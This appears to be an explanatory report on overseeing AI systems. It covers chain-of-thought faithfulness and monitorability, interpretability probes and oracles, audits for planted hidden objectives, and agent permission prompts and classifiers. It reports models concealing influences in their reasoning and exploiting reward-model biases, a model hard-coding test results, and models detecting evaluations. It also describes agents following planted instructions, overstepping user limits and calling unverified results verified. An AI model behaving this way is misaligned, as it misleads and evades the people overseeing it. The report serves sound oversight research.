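Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can't read that computation directly, so they add a hint that might sway the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-14B a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem. The model correctly chose the answer about pilgrimages. When they added that a Stanford professor favoured an answer about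 trade routes, it switched to that one. Nothing else had changed, so the hint very probably caused the switch. Over many questions, the faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in 2025. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful reasoning was also longer than the faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate that a chain of thought is complete.

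Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, and found that they acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from the scoring, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 87.5 percent of the time and the final answer only 28.6 percent, so a reviewer who sees only the answer would miss most of these influences.

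*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Mentioning a hint does not prove that the reasoning is faithful either, because a model could write that it was setting aside a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and still follow it.

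Readers may also struggle to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models from each step of their reasoning on maths problems, 50 times per step, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences each suggested there might be an error. One of them, about the position of a single point, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52 to 94 percent, while the other made no difference. Language models that read the reasoning picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline but far less well than the data allowed. Du and colleagues didn't test human mathematicians, who might do better.

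### Incomplete reasoning can still expose a plan

Reasoning that leaves things out can still reveal bad behaviour. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything about it, because doing so takes no intermediate steps. But a plan with many dependent steps may be too much to compute in one pass, and the model would then have to write some of the steps down, where a monitor can read them. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue similarly that unfaithful reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring.

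A model's reasoning is monitorable if a particular monitor, human or automated, can use it to detect the behaviour in question. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored models' reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models of the time scored high on both. The method measures ordinary reasoning, so it can't show what happens when a model tries to evade a monitor.

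Reviewers also need to know enough to judge the reasoning they read. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models judge analyses of possible security flaws, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury matched the human verdict 42 percent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. The jury unanimously accepted one analysis claiming that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The flaw didn't exist, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

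The jury's poor result suggests that a referee who knows too little law to judge a draft may also be unable to judge the reasoning behind it. It doesn't mean the material was useless, since two people who judged the same analyses agreed with each other moderately well.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

The most recent evidence suggests that chains of thought are becoming less useful for oversight. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers disclose. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning contains.

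Anthropic reported slightly more such control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier model. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for reasoning length, but still called Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors. However, Anthropic's internal tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

A model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so. OpenAI's findings about Astra came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

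The trend may well continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presents research by an OpenAI team that expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Better base models and some changes in architecture let a model do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The trend therefore seems fairly well supported, though its size is uncertain. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to Davies and Bearman, and each measures differently, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 25 and 39 percent from 2025.

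Most reviewers would never see a model's raw reasoning. Developers have reason to withhold it because rivals could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers. Reviewers would more likely get a summary, which Li and colleagues warn may omit the original's hesitation and backtracking and make the argument look more coherent than it was.

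### Turning activations into something readable

Interpretability tools bypass the written reasoning and work from the activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that tests a model's activations for one property, which a researcher chooses in advance. The researcher collects activations from many examples, labels each example, and trains the probe on them. The probe then scores new activations for whether the property is present. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning identified a security flaw, and the probes worked well. But a classifier that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected nothing beyond what the text revealed.

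To find out whether the model used this information, they removed the corresponding component from its activations. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing a random component changed it in 5 to 11. The difference is some evidence that the component mattered, but it could be due to chance.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of recurring patterns in a model's activations, called features, without anyone choosing in advance which property to look for. It breaks each activation into a few of these features, such as one for chocolate in recipes. A person or another model still has to work out what each feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

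Newer tools for reading a model's internals give their results in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. One correctly reported that developers had trained a model on risky financial advice, even though the prompt had nothing to do with finance.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, need no question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, with a score of

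1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can get a high score without being true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read, not for claims about what it was "thinking".

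*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training an oracle on the activations of models that keep a secret can leave it unable to detect the concept it should reveal. An oracle's stated confidence may be unreliable too, because research cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence a language model writes down gives almost no indication of whether its answer is right.

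### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers test these tools by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The model had learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that the software scoring its answers during training had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model exploited these biases and concealed that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes on this task relied on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the documents.

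They repeated the task with an AI agent as the auditor and no access to the training data. With written descriptions of the activations, the agent found the underlying objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without them, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. At least 85 percent of the audits failed even with the descriptions, although the agent knew there was something to find. When the agent could search the early training documents, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

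Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Their AI auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts just by chatting with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without reading any activations. It used another model to write many varied openings and collected the audited model's continuations.

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four points.

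Finding relevant evidence was often not enough. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the AI auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A skilled person might have made the connection, but the experiment did not test human auditors.

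### One audit or hundreds of drafts

A specialist who audits a model before an agency buys it can take weeks, because the result affects every later decision, but a caseworker has only a few minutes for each case. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier tools produced complex outputs that trained researchers had to interpret. Written descriptions are easier to interpret, but Anthropic's researchers read them for broad themes and try to confirm a finding by other methods before fully trusting it.

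The amount of text is also a problem. The tool writes hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, about each activation. If each description is 200 tokens long and a draft ruling is 1,000 tokens long, describing the activation at every token would produce about 150,000 words, which would take a referee ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even a sample of 50 activations would take half an hour, which by most accounts is longer than Nevada's referees spend on the entire check.

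The auditors in these experiments were AI agents or teams investigating a single model, not caseworkers reviewing a queue of decisions. The results therefore don't show whether such tools would help caseworkers catch more errors, or whether vivid but false descriptions would lead them to override more correct decisions.

Another limitation is that the tools are aimed at hidden objectives, which matter when deciding whether to use a model at all, whereas referees mostly have to catch ordinary mistakes. For example, if the system never loaded the manager's dismissal letter, the model's activations would contain no trace of it. A specialist could help more by finding a general weakness, such as a tendency to favour the employer's written statement, and warning referees about it.

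### Whether anyone needs to understand the system

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long managed without this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. London would allow an opaque system for specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it may lead to deaths that a more accurate one would have prevented.

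*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even if they are less accurate, and that this gives designers a reason to build them. A more accurate system doesn't help a patient whose doctor ignores it. But how often doctors would ignore it is an empirical question, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment readily followed unexplained ratings.

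A stronger reply is that a language model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in use. Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it recognised an evaluation in 16 percent of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote this down. The figure was below 1 percent in real conversations. The descriptions may be wrong, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally. But the possibility that it won't gives specialists a reason to look inside a model even when its test results are good.

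London's argument is also less useful to a person reviewing individual cases. Knowing that a system is right 98 percent of the time may justify using it, but it doesn't help a referee find the two bad drafts in a hundred. Testing is also harder in benefits appeals than in cancer diagnosis, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy to establish whether the cook resigned.

#### Models that people can read

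Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models simple enough to understand. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely accurate, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases misdescribes it in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which ones those are.

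Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes was equally accurate. Fewer entries also mean fewer clerical mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2 percent of two-entry forms.

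People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were a list of three rules, they could see the omission immediately.

For structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She also reports never having encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

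London objects that people may misread even a simple model. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred less accurate but readable models that they could correct. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. Still, someone has to notice the pattern before asking what it means, and a readable model makes the pattern easier to notice.

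Rudin's proposal extends only partly to language models. Its strongest evidence comes from structured data, while a draft ruling is based on hours of testimony and a pile of letters, which a list of three rules cannot process. Rudin also notes that people can handle only about seven items at once. A reviewer therefore cannot follow the calculations of a model with billions of parameters.

A designer could still make part of the process readable. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a formal program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The displayed steps are then the ones that produced the answer, although the method doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into a program. Nevada's system could similarly fill in a short form with the facts of a case and apply published rules. The referee could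 easily understand a rule that denies benefits to workers who resign, but the entry "resigned" would still depend on how the language model had weighed the manager's account against the cook's.

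## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

The Nevada referee reviews a finished ruling, but someone who supervises an agent often has to decide before the agent deletes a file, sends an email or orders a payment. The usual arrangement is a permission prompt, a request that a person allow one specific action.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent's language model proposes a command, and the software around the model shows it to the developer before running it. If the developer allows the command, the software runs it and passes the result to the model, which chooses its next step. If the developer refuses, the software notifies the model, which usually looks for another way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires this approval in manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose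 a permission mode*.

A human then reviews almost every step that matters. This oversight works only if the reviewer can judge each step from what the prompt shows, and keeps doing so through what may be hundreds of prompts in a session, so it may be less strict than it looks.

### What a prompt leaves out

A prompt usually shows the command but not its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears out old build files and then rebuilds the program. A separate file of instructions, called a Makefile, determines what the command deletes. One project's Makefile deletes only the build files and another's deletes the source code and its whole history, but the developer would see the same prompt for both. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 user reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

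The history of the task can matter as much as the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a note from a supplier and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, it asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

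The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's restriction, so even a rested, expert reviewer could approve it. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because only the agent's earlier actions make the request forbidden. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, in the request itself.

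An approval prompt would also not reveal the mistake in the earlier Nevada example, where an agent obtained the wrong employee's payroll records. A request to pay the cook $400 a week would show the amount and the account, but not whose wages the amount was based on.

People rarely notice when an attacker has taken over an agent they are working with. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6 percent of participants noticed.

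### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing reviewers more information would help. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Twenty people used each of four screens. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and a more detailed one added specifics such as the file and the recipient. A log screen also included the user's original instructions and a chronological list of everything the agent had done.

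The organised screen contained the same facts as the log screen, but it showed the user's restriction at the top, in the user's own words, with a short statement linking the relevant steps. In the invoice case, the reviewer read in this statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and then had to decide whether that broke the rules.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
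|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from having the evidence. The log screen cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 points compared with the short description. Organising the same facts cut them by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organisation might have helped a lot or not at all. It showed no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, since people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

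Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests as they saw more evidence. With every screen, they refused between five and six unsafe requests for each legitimate one, but this ratio was so favourable only because half the requests in the study were unsafe. If one request in 100 were unsafe and reviewers refused each kind at the same rates, they would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for each unsafe one they caught, whether they had the barest screen or the organised one. This may still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal only makes the agent try again, while a wrong approval sends confidential data to a stranger.

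The researchers also made sure every summary in the user study was correct. In practice, software would have to track which files came from which and work out the consequence. Their prototype detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. A confidently worded summary that omits the crucial link might reassure a reviewer more than no summary would, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of this.

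Fuller screens also take longer to read. A hundred prompts at 33 seconds each take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short description, so a busy reviewer has more reason to start approving them without reading carefully.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test of how well people notice a dangerous command among routine permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a coding environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

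The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic tested the same commands on the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model that approves or blocks proposed actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the people alone blocked six, which means that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

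| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. They caught fewer, apparently because the commands that got past the classifier were harder for people too.

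People might still have a useful role. The testers had to deal with every routine prompt, and someone who saw only the few actions the classifier was least sure about might do better. The experiment didn't include that arrangement.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many harmless requests, would produce this pattern. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command, so part of the decline could reflect differences between longer and shorter sessions.

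Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the 910 misses. If the testers had caught 17 percent throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. Some testers may also have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a codebase that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk might look more closely.

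The published results also leave out how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment, so the two can be compared only on catch rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

### Approval in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. If one in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative. A plan describes a whole piece of work, so users can compare it with what they wanted. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the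 same kind of vigilance.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent had switched them off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom.

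Developers describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7 percent) reported reading requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. These are different people from Anthropic's testers, and reading a request carefully doesn't guarantee catching a problem in it. Still, a manager shouldn't rely on reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they read requests.

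Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from customers who had agreed to this use. A language model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

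This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People may use manual approval for riskier work, which would raise its rate of harm even if they reviewed carefully. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of auto mode sessions, so auto mode would no longer have the lower rate. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind it flagged.

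Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

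### When nobody has stated the limits

Automated review has become the main alternative to frequent prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between the two, with little insight into the automated reviewer or control over it.

Independent tests of such reviewers have produced much worse results than Anthropic's experiment, because they used ambiguous requests rather than clearly dangerous ones. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks in running and maintaining software. In each task, the user's goal is clear but the wording leaves open how far the agent may go. They reported in April 2026 that Claude Code's auto mode had let through 81.0 percent of the actions that went too far.

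One reason is that the classifier never checked many of the actions. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without review, and agents sometimes used such edits to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. These edits made up 36.8 percent of all actions that changed something. But the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the excessive actions it checked, and it blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones.

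In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer software. Claude Code's checker approved 54 percent of the forbidden actions, Qwen Code's approved 80 percent, and OpenAI Codex's approved 93 percent. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so these rates can't be used to rank the products. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

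The checkers mostly lacked the information they needed. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that only the user's own files should be deleted. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

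Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. When the checkers judged the same actions again, they missed 8 to 26 percent of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked only 2 or 3 percent of the permitted ones. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. Without this sentence, a stronger checking model missed slightly more than the usual model for Codex and Qwen Code. It missed less for Claude Code, but only because it refused to give a verdict on many actions, which the software treats as a block.

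Calling all of the original approvals errors is a little harsh, because the rules existed only in the benchmark's answer key. The results also don't measure how often the classifier fails in everyday use, where many requests are clearer. In Anthropic's own March 2026 test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

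Unlike the classifier, the user who wrote the request knows that only their own files should be deleted, and could catch the mistake if the approval prompt showed who owned each file. Someone else assigned to review the agent would have no more information than the classifier. But even for the user, it would be better if the agent asked "Whose files?" once before starting than if it requested approval for each deletion. Yang and colleagues recommend such questions but didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask them. The sentences they added were also complete and correct, while a real user would probably forget some of the limits.

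### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to let people set rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

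One group approved or refused each action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, compared with about 40 percent for people who wrote rules. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The group with model review blocked 54 percent, but its lead over the rule-writers was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

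The rules decided little in advance because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. Most excessive actions therefore still reached them as ordinary approval prompts, and they approved two thirds of these. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead were approved automatically under an "allow" rule.

| Action beyond the task | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
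|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

Choosing "ask" returned the decisions to the person, but that doesn't explain why the person then approved more of them. The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see some of these prompts. But the rule-writers stopped less overreach even when Yan counted everything their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

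"Ask" was often a sensible choice. A rule against spending money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport that the user had requested. Reading private information was the only category in which every action went beyond the task, and 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" for it. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit for each trip, might have settled more decisions in advance.

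Not every approval of overreach is a mistake. A traveller may be glad that the assistant offers to confirm the flight, even if they didn't ask it to. Yan's measure counts approving this as a failure because it wasn't part of the task. Approving access to private messages seems more worrying, though some people may have thought that useful too.

The rules cut the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time because people also had to write the rules. The group with fewer prompts was also less protected than the group that decided on every action, which is a reason not to judge a permission system by how rarely it interrupts people.

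### Fatigue, missing information and lack of expertise

A failure comes from fatigue if the same person would have avoided it after fewer prompts. The best evidence for such failures is the fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers, and the natural remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each needless prompt leaves less of it for a dangerous one. Its results come from modelling, not experiments with people.

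The testers' catch rates give a rough idea of how much this remedy could help. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person reviewing all 1,000 would catch about 0.5 dangerous actions on average, because the catch rate is 5 percent for most of the session. If a filter passed on only 40 actions, six of them dangerous, the catch rate would stay near 17 percent and the person would catch about one. That is nearly double, but about nine of the ten dangerous actions would still go ahead unless the filter itself blocked some.

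Alertness does not prevent failures caused by missing information. The invoice file and the Makefile are examples, and the drop in unsafe approvals from 55.0 to 32.5 percent on Hossain's screens suggests that missing information is a major cause. A system can supply some of this information by trying the action out. Wu and colleagues built a tool that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files it changes and what it tries to send, and gives a short report to an AI approver. If the approver refuses, the tool restores the earlier state.

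They tested it on tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a program that deleted or overwrote important files. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of these tasks, compared with at least 35.3 percent under six other systems. The tool blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks in which the command was the same but harmless. Nobody has tested whether people would do as well with the same reports. The method can't undo anything that leaves the copy, such as an email, so the tool cuts off the network while the command runs.

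Lack of expertise is harder to isolate. Some commands show what they will do, but only to a reader who knows the notation. Anthropic describes the people in its study as professional testers and, in a chart, as developers, but they approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, so a relevant job apparently isn't enough. It is unclear from the study how many of them misunderstood the command and how many never read it. Researchers could find out by showing people a command they had approved, on its own, and asking what it would do. Those who recognised the danger at once had probably not been paying attention. If they recognised it only after seeing the files involved, the prompt had lacked information. Those who still saw no danger would need training, or would need to be replaced by a more expert reviewer.

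The approvals in Yan's study don't fit any of these causes well. The session was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and judging whether to buy a lounge pass takes no special knowledge. People may have liked what the assistant offered. A person answering a permission prompt decides whether to consent as well as whether the agent has made a mistake, and someone who is happy with the action may approve it without checking whether it was part of the task.

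## Checking long multi-step work after it is done

A person can check an agent's work after it has finished instead of approving its actions one at a time. The reviewer then has the result and usually a trace, a record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. Reviewing afterwards avoids constant interruptions from permission prompts and lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together. But the reviewer has far more to read, and some of the agent's actions may already have had effects.

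### How errors build up

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each one, whatever happened before. The chance that it makes at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

About 39 percent of such tasks therefore go wrong somewhere. At 69 steps, an error is more likely than not.

If a 50-step task contains one error, a reviewer who reads ten steps at random has a one in five chance of reading the step where it occurred. Reading all 50 steps at a minute each would take 50 minutes.

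Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only a baseline. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the true chance of a flawless run can be well above or below the formula's estimate. For example, errors may come in clusters. If each original error leads to four more on average, an agent with the same overall error rate makes an original error at only 0.2 percent of steps. About 10 percent of its 50-step tasks then go wrong, instead of 39 percent, but each of those tasks contains several errors.

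Wang and colleagues cite several findings that suggest one error makes the next more likely. In one coding system, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain part of that difference. In a more controlled experiment, a model's accuracy fell after researchers put wrong outputs into its history.

Agents can also recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance per step of causing permanent failure. Without correction, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25 percent chance of correcting an error, about six in ten survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why success on a long task depends so heavily on whether anyone notices mistakes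 along the way.

#### Early errors that last

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together to find out where errors begin. In 74 runs, the agents kept a wrong belief and reused it. In 36, they drifted from the goal or plan, and in 23, a single error influenced several later events.

The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through, and roughly another two thirds of the run passed before the failure appeared. A reviewer who works backwards from a strange result may therefore have to read most of the trace to find its cause. If the Nevada agent got the wrong employee's payroll records at step 3, it could do the next 47 steps correctly and still pay the cook the wrong amount. The later steps would be consistent with one another, so the reviewer would have to compare the name on the payroll record with the name on the claim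 to find the error.

The traces often contained the evidence a reviewer would need. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

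These figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model, Claude, did the analysis, and no person checked a sample of it. In 59 percent of the 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the error within one step of the human label. Some disagreement is natural because Claude and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from an early mistake.

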